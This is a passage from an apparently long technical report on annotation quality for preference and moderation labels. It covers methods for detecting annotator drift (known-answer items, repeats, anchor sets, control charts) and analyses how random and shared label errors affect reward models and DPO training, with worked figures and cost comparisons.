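None of the training studies described here used preference labels, so their results may not apply to preference work. A trial could test this by randomly assigning groups of six annotators to discussion sessions, to practice with written feedback but no discussion, or to the same number of hours of ordinary labelling. All annotators would label new pairs alone before and after. Some pairs would contain a planted factual error, others would have an answer in the guidelines, and the rest would be matters of taste, for which the researchers would also collect the choices of several hundred users.

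The trial would need many groups, because annotators who attend the same session no longer judge independently. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in how often annotators match the users' majority, at the 5% significance level, the trial would need about 1,250 judgements in each of the two conditions compared if all judgements were independent. If each annotator labels 50 pairs and judgements within a group have a correlation of just 0.01, it would need four times as many, about 5,000 judgements or 17 groups per condition. That is roughly 300 annotators in all, far fewer than the 6,400 who worked on HelpSteer3.

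The researchers should report agreement within and between groups, the share of planted errors that annotators caught, and how closely annotators' choices on matters of taste matched users' choices. If discussion helped annotators catch errors but also moved their tastes away from the users', teams should keep holding sessions but limit them to facts and guidelines. If practice with written feedback worked as well as discussion, teams could use it instead of meetings.

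## Tracking drift with known-answer and repeated items

A team can leave a calibration session in full agreement and judge the same kind of item differently six months later. Quality managers call this drift. A team's scores can also fall for other reasons while everyone judges exactly as before, and this is easy to mistake for drift.

### Four reasons a score can fall

Suppose auditors agree with a team's labels 90% of the time in January and 85% of the time in June. The annotators may have changed, perhaps because they are tired or bored, though practice usually improves their work. The rules may have changed, with some annotators still applying the old ones. Staff may have turned over. If half the team leaves and auditors agree with the newcomers 80% of the time, the average falls to 85% even though nobody has got worse. The items may also have become harder.

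Tired annotators need shorter sessions, newcomers need training, and annotators confused by a new rule need another calibration session. If the score fell because the items became harder, the team may be doing nothing wrong, and a client that penalises the vendor is penalising it for the difficulty of the work.

Preference items tend to get harder because the developer uses each batch of labels to improve the model that writes the next batch of answers. Under the reward-model formula given earlier, if one answer leads by two points, annotators prefer it 88% of the time, and two annotators agree 79% of the time. If the gap shrinks to half a point, annotators who are just as careful as before prefer the better answer 62% of the time and agree only 53% of the time.

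*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes more than 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Over time, annotators rated many more pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure" and fewer "significantly better". Meta attributes this shift to its models improving, which is probably the main cause. But Meta also asked for harder prompts as the project went on, brought in more annotators, and noted that annotators were becoming more familiar with the task. The ratings alone can't show how much each of these changes contributed, or whether annotators simply became less decisive.

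The same report shows how much the mix of pairs can affect an overall score. One of Meta's reward models matched the annotator's choice on 79% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67% of the "better" pairs, 60% of the "slightly better" pairs and 55% of the rest. If those four groups made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the data, overall accuracy would be 69%. Reversing the shares would lower it to 61%, even if accuracy within each group stayed the same. Reporting results by group helps, but the groups come from the annotators' own ratings, which can also drift, so it is safer to keep some of the items the same.

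### Known-answer items

A known-answer item has an answer that experts fixed in advance, and the person doing the work can't tell it from an ordinary item. For moderation, the team can use old posts that several experts independently decided the same way. For preference work, it can pair a good answer with a copy that contains a deliberate factual error, or choose pairs on which a large panel was nearly unanimous. These pairs have an obvious winner, so they test attention and knowledge of the rules, but not taste.

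Test items should come from the same sources as ordinary work, look like it and arrive at random times. The team also needs to replace them regularly, because workers can learn to recognise them.

School testing uses this method on a large scale. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes how 1,329 raters scored short written answers from US school tests on a scale from 0 to 2. Known-answer responses made up 5% of their work. Raters gave 644,670 scores to 15,087 such responses, or about 485 scores per rater. Supervisors also had two raters independently score 15% of the responses, and they looked more closely at the work of raters whose results seemed weak on either check.

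With a similar share, Miguel, the Facebook moderator in Phoenix, would have judged about 75 known-answer posts among his 1,500 weekly decisions, more than the auditors checked. Experts would have had to settle the answer to each of those posts only once.

Planting too many bad items can change the judgement that the team wants to measure. A 2018 study by Levari and colleagues found that people widen a category when its members become rare, and that warnings and incentives didn't prevent this. A moderator who sees fewer and fewer threats may start to count harsh insults as threats, and planting many threats could hide this change. A later section covers a related problem with planted threats in airport security.

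### Repeated items

A repeated item is one that the same person has judged before, and it needs no answer key. The team shows it again without warning, after enough time and other work for the person to forget the first decision.

The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose a moderator judges 100 old posts again and changes 20 decisions. If 10 change from "keep" to "remove" and 10 the other way, the moderator is inconsistent but no stricter than before. If 18 change to "remove" and only 2 to "keep", the moderator has almost certainly become stricter, because 20 coin tosses would split that unevenly less than once in a thousand tries.

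Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, planned for drift better than most annotation projects do. Two of the researchers read 1,000 passages from papers on language technology that contained the phrase "rather than", and marked whether each use annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, and each batch repeated 40 of its early passages later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other to 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. These changes give no evidence that either annotator became easier or harder to annoy during a batch.

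The second annotator found 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Chance would produce a gap of that size about once in twenty tries. The researchers couldn't tell from the repeated passages whether the annotator's standard had changed, because every repeat appeared in the same batch as the original. If they had also repeated a few dozen passages from the first batch in the second, they could have compared the annotator's two judgements of the same text.

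A changed answer can also be an improvement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled attempts at social influence in the same texts before and after a long annotation project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.44 (Krippendorff's alpha), and their time per text fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. The study points out that perfect agreement with their old labels would have ruled out any gain in competence. Agreement among annotators with expert knowledge rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, which is weak evidence that they had learned something. Repeated items with expert answers would show whether the new labels were better.

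Some texts naturally contain repeated phrases, which makes it possible to check a labeller's consistency without adding repeat items. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes how one person marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which the same formulas recur. The study compared the analyses of identical or nearly identical phrases from rounds weeks or months apart. The study acknowledges that stock phrases are the easiest to treat consistently, so the result is an upper limit on consistency in the rest of the text.

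The more widely used preference datasets seldom have the same person rate an answer twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out in their position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is an exception. People reversed slight preferences so often in its three-day retest that the team trained and tested its reward model on only 291 pairs with a clear preference, out of 821 judgements. The labels it kept are more repeatable, but they can't be used to measure how the model performs on close calls.

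### A fixed anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of items that the team judges again at regular intervals. The items may or may not have known answers. A team could take 200 preference pairs from January, record how the January annotators split on each, and mix a few into everybody's work every month. New annotators should judge them too, so the team can compare newcomers with the people they replaced.

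When test organisations reuse a question, they use old student papers to check whether the new raters mark it as the original raters did. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) study the usual method in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*. The new raters also score papers from the first occasion, and if they give those papers lower scores than the original raters did, they are stricter. If scores fall only on the new papers, it is more likely that the students did worse.

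The table shows what a team would expect to see if only one cause were at work.

| Cause | Agreement on new items | Results on the anchor set | Repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator tires | Falls for that person | Fall for that person | That person changes more answers |
| The rules change | Often falls for a while | Change on items the new rule covers | Many people change the same items in the same direction |
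| Weaker staff join | Falls on average | Are lower for newcomers, steady for the others | People who stayed answer as before |
| Items become harder | Falls for everybody | Stay the same | People answer as before |

If agreement on new pairs falls from 76% to 68% while agreement on the January pairs only slips from 75% to 74%, the new pairs have probably become harder. If agreement on the January pairs also falls, to 67%, the team should look for a change in the people or the rules.

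Anchor sets become less useful over time. In preference work, pairs from an old model may become too easy to reveal much, and annotators may recognise the model's style. Facts go out of date and guidelines change, so the team needs to record which version of the guidelines each answer follows. It should also replace the set gradually, because after a complete swap on a single day it couldn't tell whether a later change came from the annotators or from the new items. Swapping a fifth of the items every quarter, and having people judge the old and new items side by side for a few weeks, lets the team tell the two apart.

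### Control charts

Even steady workers have good and bad weeks by chance. A control chart shows how much variation to expect, so that a manager doesn't react to every bad week. Walter Shewhart developed the idea for factories in the 1920s. The version for error rates, called a p-chart, plots the share of errors in each sample against two limits:

upper limit = p̄ + 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

lower limit = p̄ − 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

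Here p̄ is the normal error rate, estimated over a period when the work was stable, and n is the number of items in each sample. If the lower limit is negative, zero is used instead. A result outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause.

With 55 items a week and a normal error rate of 5%, the upper limit is about 13.8%, so it takes 8 errors to trigger an alarm. A worker whose error rate stays at 5% makes 8 or more errors in only about 0.6% of weeks, but a site with 1,000 such moderators would still have about six false alarms a week. An alarm alone therefore shouldn't count as proof of poor work.

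The chart is slow to detect real changes in samples this small. If the worker's error rate doubles to 10%, the chart raises an alarm in only about 18% of weeks. The chance of no alarm in the first four weeks is 45%, and in that time a moderator with Miguel's workload would make about 300 extra mistakes. Combining four weeks into one sample of 220 items lowers the upper limit to 9.4% and increases the chance of an alarm to about 62%, but the manager then gets only one result a month.

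A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, makes better use of small samples by carrying evidence over from week to week:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

S_t is the running total after week t, x_t is the number of errors that week, and k is an allowance set between the normal number of errors and the number the manager wants to detect. In the example, 55 items would normally contain 2.75 errors, or 5.5 if the error rate doubled, so 4 is a good allowance. The total starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it reaches a chosen limit, here 5.

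Suppose a worker makes 5, 6, 5 and 7 errors in four consecutive weeks. The p-chart gives no alarm in any of those weeks, but the cumulative sum rises from 1 to 3, then 4, then 7, and triggers an alarm in the fourth week. With these settings, the two charts give false alarms about equally often, so it is fair to compare how quickly they detect a change.

| True error rate | Average wait for an alarm, p-chart | Average wait for an alarm, cumulative sum |
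|---|---|---|
| 5% (every alarm is false) | about 170 weeks | about 170 weeks |
| 7.5% | 19 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 10% | 5.5 weeks | 3.8 weeks |

The cumulative sum is better for gradual drift. The p-chart is easier to explain and good enough for sudden, severe failures.

Neither chart shows the cause of an alarm. An alarm on a chart of ordinary audit results could mean that the work has become harder or the auditor stricter. Charting known-answer or anchor items instead rules out most such explanations. Charting the whole team also helps, because 20 people with 55 items each give a weekly sample of 1,100, which lowers the upper limit to 7%. If an unclear new rule raised everybody's error rate to 7.5%, the team chart would trigger an alarm in about three weeks out of four, but any one person's chart would do so in only about one week in twenty.

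### COPC's Variance Significance Factor

COPC recommends a simpler calculation in its manual for managers. The Variance Significance Factor, or VSF, measures how much results vary:

VSF = 6 × standard deviation / average

COPC considers variation out of control when the VSF is above 1.0, and tells managers to start working on outliers. Between 0.7 and 1.0, there is still room for improvement, and below 0.7 the variation is relatively in control. An average of 15 with a standard deviation of 3 gives a VSF of 1.2.

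The formula gives contradictory results for quality scores, depending on whether they are recorded as accuracy or as error rates. Suppose everyone on a team is truly 95% accurate and auditors check 55 items from each person. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. If the manager records accuracy, the VSF is about 0.19, which is well in control. If the manager records the error rate from the same audits, the average is 5% and the VSF is about 3.5, which is far out of control.

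Accuracy scores can also hide large differences between team members. If half a team gets every item right and the other half gets 80% right, the average is 90% and the standard deviation is 10 points. The VSF is 0.67, so the team would count as relatively in control under COPC's rule, although half its members get one item in five wrong.

When the VSF is above 1.0, COPC advises managers to focus on people more than one standard deviation from the average. In a bell curve, about a third of people are always that far away, even if they differ only by luck. COPC is right to identify outliers by their distance from the average rather than by missed targets. But the VSF ignores how many items the auditors checked, so it can't show how far from the average someone must be to count as an outlier. The VSF is more defensible for call lengths, where there is no second way to express the same result.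 For error rates, managers should use a control chart.

### Tired annotators and other explanations

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to explain a decline without known-answer or repeated items. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches. Their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the largest drop between the fourth and fifth. Randolph's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which it assumes is one divided by the number of labels, or 20% here. Without that correction, two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

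The researchers recorded the time of every label. Hurrying doesn't seem to be the cause, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. Agreement was only slightly lower for longer tweets and was the same for tweets that looked more like another language, so the researchers conclude that difficulty isn't the main cause. That is plausible, but length and language are crude measures of difficulty, and most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", which irony and indirect criticism often make hard to tell apart.

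They also found that the students gave the same label several times in a row more often as the project went on, and took this as a sign that the students were labelling without thinking. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But careful labelling also produces runs. If tweets arrive in random order and a share p_k of them gets label k, the average run is 1/(1 − Σp_k²). The final dataset's mix of labels gives 1.6, and a mix of 60% neutral, 35% negative and 5% positive gives 1.9. A change in the tweets, or in how readily a student called them neutral, could therefore explain much of the increase.

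Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98. When their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. But later batches took longer, partly because of coursework and tests, so anything else that worsened during the project would have produced the same pattern. To separate the effects of timing and batch, the researchers would need to compare tweets labelled quickly and slowly within the same batch.

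A score of 0.98 is also suspiciously high for tweets where two labels are so hard to tell apart. For 901 tweets, all three students must have been working through the list at nearly the same time. The software hid their labels from one another, but it couldn't stop them from talking. If they did talk, the early agreement was inflated, and the later figures are closer to how they judge alone. Repeating 50 early tweets for each student at the end would have helped settle this. If the students had mostly given the same labels as before, a change in their judgement would be unlikely to explain the decline.

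CIFAR-10H provides clearer evidence of individual lapses. In this dataset, 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat and truck. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. If every worker had stayed at the average accuracy of 94.9%, chance would have produced one or two such drops. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder images can't explain the declines.

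Nine of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks. One of them got nine of the ten checks right, even though this worker's accuracy fell to about 15% for roughly 20 photographs before recovering. With ten checks among 200 photographs, a worker usually fails only one check during a lapse of that length. Attention checks are therefore better at finding people who never pay attention than people who stop for a while. Still, the 18 workers are only 0.7% of the total, and this was a short, easy task.

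Professionals' accuracy can also vary within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the false alarm rate was 17% in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. They propose a system that decides whether a person or a model should handle each case, using the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. To test it on chest X-rays, they based a simulated expert on the way radiologists' reports vary over a week. The realistic variation was too small to change who should handle a case, so they enlarged it. The system then improved results, which shows that it can follow strong drift, but not that radiologists drift enough to need it.

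### Drift in essay scoring

Scoring firms have the best data on drift, because they plant known-answer responses throughout their work. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of about 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 2, and this average didn't change meaningfully as the raters went on working. But individual trends differed, so some raters must have become more accurate and others less accurate, which an average for the whole workforce wouldn't show.

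The study, by an employee of the scoring firm Measurement Incorporated, also concludes that individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the statistical model represents each rater's change over time as a straight line. The daily ups and downs in its predictions must therefore come from the questions and responses the rater happened to receive.

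Differences between those responses accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 3% for differences between raters and under 1% for differences between teams. Most of the rest was unexplained. Two equally good raters can therefore score quite differently on a handful of known-answer items if one receives harder items. A fair comparison requires giving both raters the same items or adjusting for how often other people get each item right.

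Staff turnover may do little harm to accuracy, since raters in the study who had worked on many scoring projects were no more accurate than newcomers. Neither a higher degree nor a current teaching job made a difference. Scores on the qualifying test did predict later accuracy, but only weakly. Everyone in the study had passed that test, so the result doesn't show that a firm could safely replace its raters with untested people. Raters were slightly less accurate on evening shifts than on day shifts, by 0.012 points, but they chose their own shifts, so tiredness may not be the cause.

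Over longer periods, drift in essay scoring seems real but small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises changes between successive rounds of a testing programme. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while raters became slightly stricter on short English answers. For essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales that span 432 to 582 points.

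Preference labels may be less stable than these raters' scores. The raters had scoring rules, expert examples and constant monitoring, and leniency on one trait could offset strictness on another. If all of a developer's annotators gradually came to prefer longer answers, nothing would offset the change, and the reward model would learn it. Agreement among the annotators might rise as this happened, but the shift would show when they relabelled an anchor set of comparisons in which the shorter answer won in January.

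## What label errors do to the trained model

Developers pay for audits, second labels and retests in the hope of a better model. Cutting the annotators' error rate from 20% to 10% might improve that model a lot or hardly at all, depending mainly on whether annotators make mistakes at random or tend to make the same ones.

### Random flips

The formula given earlier, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that an annotator prefers the first, is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It also works in reverse. If a share p of labels favour the first answer, the gap is:

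r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of zero, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 2.2 points.

Suppose that annotators sometimes click the wrong answer, and that this reverses a share e of the labels at random. The share that favours the first answer is then:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, q is 0.74. The reward model learns a gap of 1.05 points, slightly less than half the true gap, but still ranks the right answer first. With enough labels, it will rank any pair correctly if e is below one half, because q is then above one half whenever p is.

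Large gaps shrink the most. At the same error rate, a pair of answers that splits people 60% to 40% keeps about 60% of its gap, while a pair that splits them 99% to 1% keeps only 29%. A developer that only picks the best of several answers needs the right order, so it can tolerate this. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap matters too. Suppose 99% of people prefer a good answer to one bad answer, and 90% prefer it to another. The first bad answer should score 2.4 points lower than the second. With 20% of labels flipped, it scores only 0.3 points lower, so training does much less to steer the chatbot away from it.

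### The price of noise in labels

Flips also slow learning. On a close pair, the share of n labels that favour the first answer has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, with or without flips. But flips shrink the distance between that share and 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e. To make up for this, the standard error has to shrink by the same factor, which takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

| Error rate | Labels needed to replace one error-free label |
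|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

Cutting errors from 20% to 10% therefore helps as much as collecting about 1.8 times as many labels. Cutting them from 40% to 30% helps as much as collecting four times as many, and cutting them from 10% to 5% helps as much as collecting only about 1.3 times as many. If all disagreement between annotators were error, (1 − 2e)² would equal 2A − 1, where e is the error rate and A is the agreement between two annotators. A project with 63% agreement would then need 3.8 labels to match one error-free label, and a project with 73% agreement would need 2.2.

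The accuracy gained from 1.8 times as many labels, the equivalent of halving a 20% error rate, depends on the data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an estimate from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, halving the error rate would add about 0.9 points. On a safety dataset that Shen and colleagues tested, doubling the data added 2.4 to 4.7 points, so halving the error rate would add 2 to 4.

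In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly to make the preferred answers more likely. To correct for flipped labels, their version multiplies the usual training loss for each label by 1 − e, subtracts e times the loss for the opposite label, and divides the result by 1 − 2e, so that the flips cancel out on average. They prove that this method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean data.

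The proof assumes that flips are random, equally likely on every pair and rarer than correct labels. It also assumes that the developer knows e, that the starting model's answers are varied enough to learn from, and that the chatbot has a much simpler mathematical form than real ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) objects to the assumption of equal error rates, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The factor is only approximate for clear pairs. If 90% of people prefer one answer, cutting errors from 20% to 10% improves the measurement of the gap as much as collecting about 2.3 times as many labels. The calculation treats one preference as the true one for each pair, so it shouldn't be applied to disagreements about taste.

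### Errors that annotators share

Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 1 point, but annotators unknowingly give the long answer a bonus of 1.5 points. They then choose the long answer 62% of the time. Chance may produce a majority for the short answer with a handful of labels, but almost never with 10,000. Buying more labels therefore makes the reward model more certain to learn the wrong ranking. Taking the majority vote of five annotators also makes the error worse, because the majority would choose the long answer 72% of the time.

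*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) proves a similar result for DPO with the correction for flips. The model's shortfall disappears as the data grow if the flips are random, but part of it may remain with any amount of data if the errors can follow any pattern.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports an extreme case in which 55% and 60% of human preferences in two simulated tasks contradicted the programmed measure of success. The paper calls these labels exceptionally noisy, but random choices would contradict the measure only about half the time. If the 60% isn't a chance result from a small sample, people were probably judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked, and more such labels would not have helped.

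A shared taste for style can have the same effect on language models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on easy comparisons, where the better answer had the more appealing style, and hard ones, where it had the less appealing style. An earlier Skywork model chose the better answer in 89% of the easy comparisons but only 42% of the hard ones, which is worse than chance.

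### Experiments with reversed labels

Researchers can measure the effect of random errors by deliberately reversing labels. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four reward models on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. The researchers' description of the datasets as extremely "noise invariant" is too generous, because guessing gets half the pairs right. For example, a model that falls from 70% to 62% keeps 89% of its accuracy but loses two-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

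*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Its model's score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. With two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so randomizing half the labels does about as much damage as reversing a quarter of them.

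*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed up to half the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 comparisons, and trained a small and a larger reward model on each version. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy on the test pairs by only 0.9 points. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the small model, and 33% for the larger one. These results are roughly in line with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that the gap will halve at 25% for close pairs and 19% for pairs that split 90% to 10%.

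Wu concludes that standard accuracy tests hide the damage. This is partly because the test labels contain errors too. If 20% of them are wrong, a model that is right about 80% of pairs appears to be right about 68%, and a real loss of 5 points looks like 3. However, a smaller score gap isn't necessarily harmful, because doubling every score would restore the gap without changing any ranking. Changes in ranking are better evidence of harm. The model trained with 10% of labels reversed ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and the model trained with 30% reversed ranked 20% of them differently, although some of these differences might have happened with any change to the training data.

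The correlation between scores and length also rose as Wu reversed more labels, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Random mistakes by annotators may therefore strengthen a systematic bias in the reward model, perhaps because length is easy to learn when the other signals are weak.

Wu also found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This result is harder to explain, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts the opposite. Reversing the labels on a pair that splits 55% to 45% changes the evidence only slightly, whereas reversing them on a pair that splits 95% to 5% teaches the model something clearly false. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it to concentrate quality control on close pairs.

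A low rate of label errors does little harm to a finished chatbot, but the harm grows quickly at higher rates. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's choices as the truth, added errors to them, and used DPO to train a smaller model to summarise posts and hold conversations. They measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before this training. Another 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. One would expect this pattern from the table above, where the effect of errors grows slowly up to about 20% and then very fast.

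Even with 45% errors, the trained model won more than half the time. At 50%, when the labels held no information, training made the model worse. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference when errors were more common on close pairs but the overall rate was the same. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always favouring the better answer, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper's theory predicts the same trend only with more comparisons.

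Changing the training method can recover some of the loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews with 40% of the preference labels reversed. Its average score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with a version corrected for the flip rate, the same score as with clean labels. The test favoured the correction, because the team had removed close pairs beforehand and had chosen the flip rate itself. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tested the same correction on two public datasets, using the true flip rate, and its own method still did better.

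*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of reversed labels rose from 0% to 40%. The method it proposes was more accurate at both levels but lost nearly as much, falling from 66.2% to 58.8%. Strengthening the usual safeguards against overfitting didn't help in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and sometimes did harm.

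### Experiments with cleaned labels

Reversing labels shows how much random errors harm the trained model, but real datasets also contain bad prompts, pairs of equally poor answers and mistakes that labellers share. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) therefore cleaned four existing datasets with 13 automated methods and used DPO to train Meta's Llama3-8B on each cleaned version. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers.

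In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the model scored lower than one trained on the original data. Only one method improved the score on all four datasets. It scored each pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of them contradicted the label. On HelpSteer2, whose vendor had already reviewed its annotations, this method raised the score only from 6.51 to 6.83, and eight of the 13 methods lowered it. This method may also have had an advantage, because the final scores came from another public reward model, which could easily favour the same responses as the six used for filtering.

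Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare answers from models trained on cleaned and original data. For most cleaning methods, the model trained on cleaned data won or tied more than 50% of the comparisons. But this measure counts ties in favour of cleaning, so a useless method would also score above 50%. They suggest removing 20% to 30% of the data, but their own scores don't support this very well. They tested two methods on four datasets at removal rates from 10% to 40%, and in four of those eight cases the model scored highest with only 10% removed.

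Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. An example helps to explain why. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a method flags 150 of the wrong labels and 100 of the right ones. If the errors are random, n labels with an error rate of e are equivalent to n(1 − 2e)² error-free labels.

| Treatment of the 250 flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels left | Worth in error-free labels |
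|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1,000 | 200 | 360 |
| Reverse their labels | 1,000 | 150 | 490 |
| Remove them | 750 | 50 | 563 |

If the method were no better than picking pairs at random, removal would leave 750 pairs with 20% errors, which would be only as useful as 270 correctly labelled pairs. Reversing a label also doesn't help when both answers are bad. Yeh and Li found that many of the flagged pairs in HelpSteer2 came from poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products.

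Liu and colleagues got better results from reversing labels in the Skywork project, which gathered 40 million existing preference pairs. They discarded 14 million and trained a reward model on the other 26 million. The model averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%. Their process had used human-checked examples to guide language models, so it was probably better than most of Yeh and Li's methods at finding labels that were backwards.

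In an early version of the same project, training on another 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the initial model, but adding curated pairs did. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

The checking procedure mattered more than having a person do it. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work improved the score by 0.4 points. That gain may be due to chance, since the three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them. Giving annotators notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points. The full procedure, which required a web search for factual claims and a test run for code, raised it to 3.2. For a developer with a fixed budget, these results are a good argument for giving annotators more time and better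 tools.

### A second label, an expert or a new pair

A developer with money left over can label the same pairs again, pay experts to check them, or buy new pairs. For test sets, *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the number of labels is fixed and the aim is to find the more accurate of two classifiers, it is usually best to label more items once each. Having three people vote on each item increases the average difference between the classifiers' measured scores by a factor of at most 1.5. Using the same labels on three times as many items instead reduces the noise in that difference by a factor of √3 (about 1.73). The result can fail if new items are expensive, or if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

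The evidence on training data is more mixed. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) compared 12,000 examples with one label each and 4,000 examples with three. According to Dorner and Hardt, it favoured single labels for fine-tuning language models when the errors were realistic. *ActiveLab* (2023), which used software to choose examples for relabelling, found that relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. These results are compatible, because sending every item to three people wastes most of the extra labels on items that were already right.

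The table compares the options for preference data with 20% random errors. The illustrative prices are $1 for a label, another $1 to create a new pair, and $8 for an expert, who is assumed to be wrong 5% of the time. The gain is measured in error-free labels, as before.

| Purchase | Cost | Gain | Cost per error-free label gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair with one label | $2 | 0.36 | $5.60 |
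| Second label on an old pair, dropping the pair if the labels differ | $1 | 0.17 | $5.90 |
| Two more labels on an old pair, then a majority vote | $2 | 0.27 | $7.50 |
| Expert check of a random pair | $8 | 0.45 | $17.80 |
| Expert check of a pair on which two annotators disagreed | $8 | 0.81 | $9.90 |

New pairs are the best purchase if they are cheap to make, as when a model writes both answers to a prompt the developer already has. If creating a pair costs $2 instead of $1, second labels become cheaper than new pairs. This could happen when a specialist has to write the prompt or each answer takes hours of computing. Dropping pairs also removes disagreements about taste, so a developer that wants to learn about them should keep both labels. Dorner and Hardt cite research that found separate labels more useful for training than combined ones when disagreement is common.

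Choosing pairs carefully can make each new label more useful. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that its method of choosing informative pairs produced higher-quality data on a tight budget. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, suggests choosing informative annotators too. It cautions that methods for choosing pairs often rely on simplified versions of the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good those approximations are.

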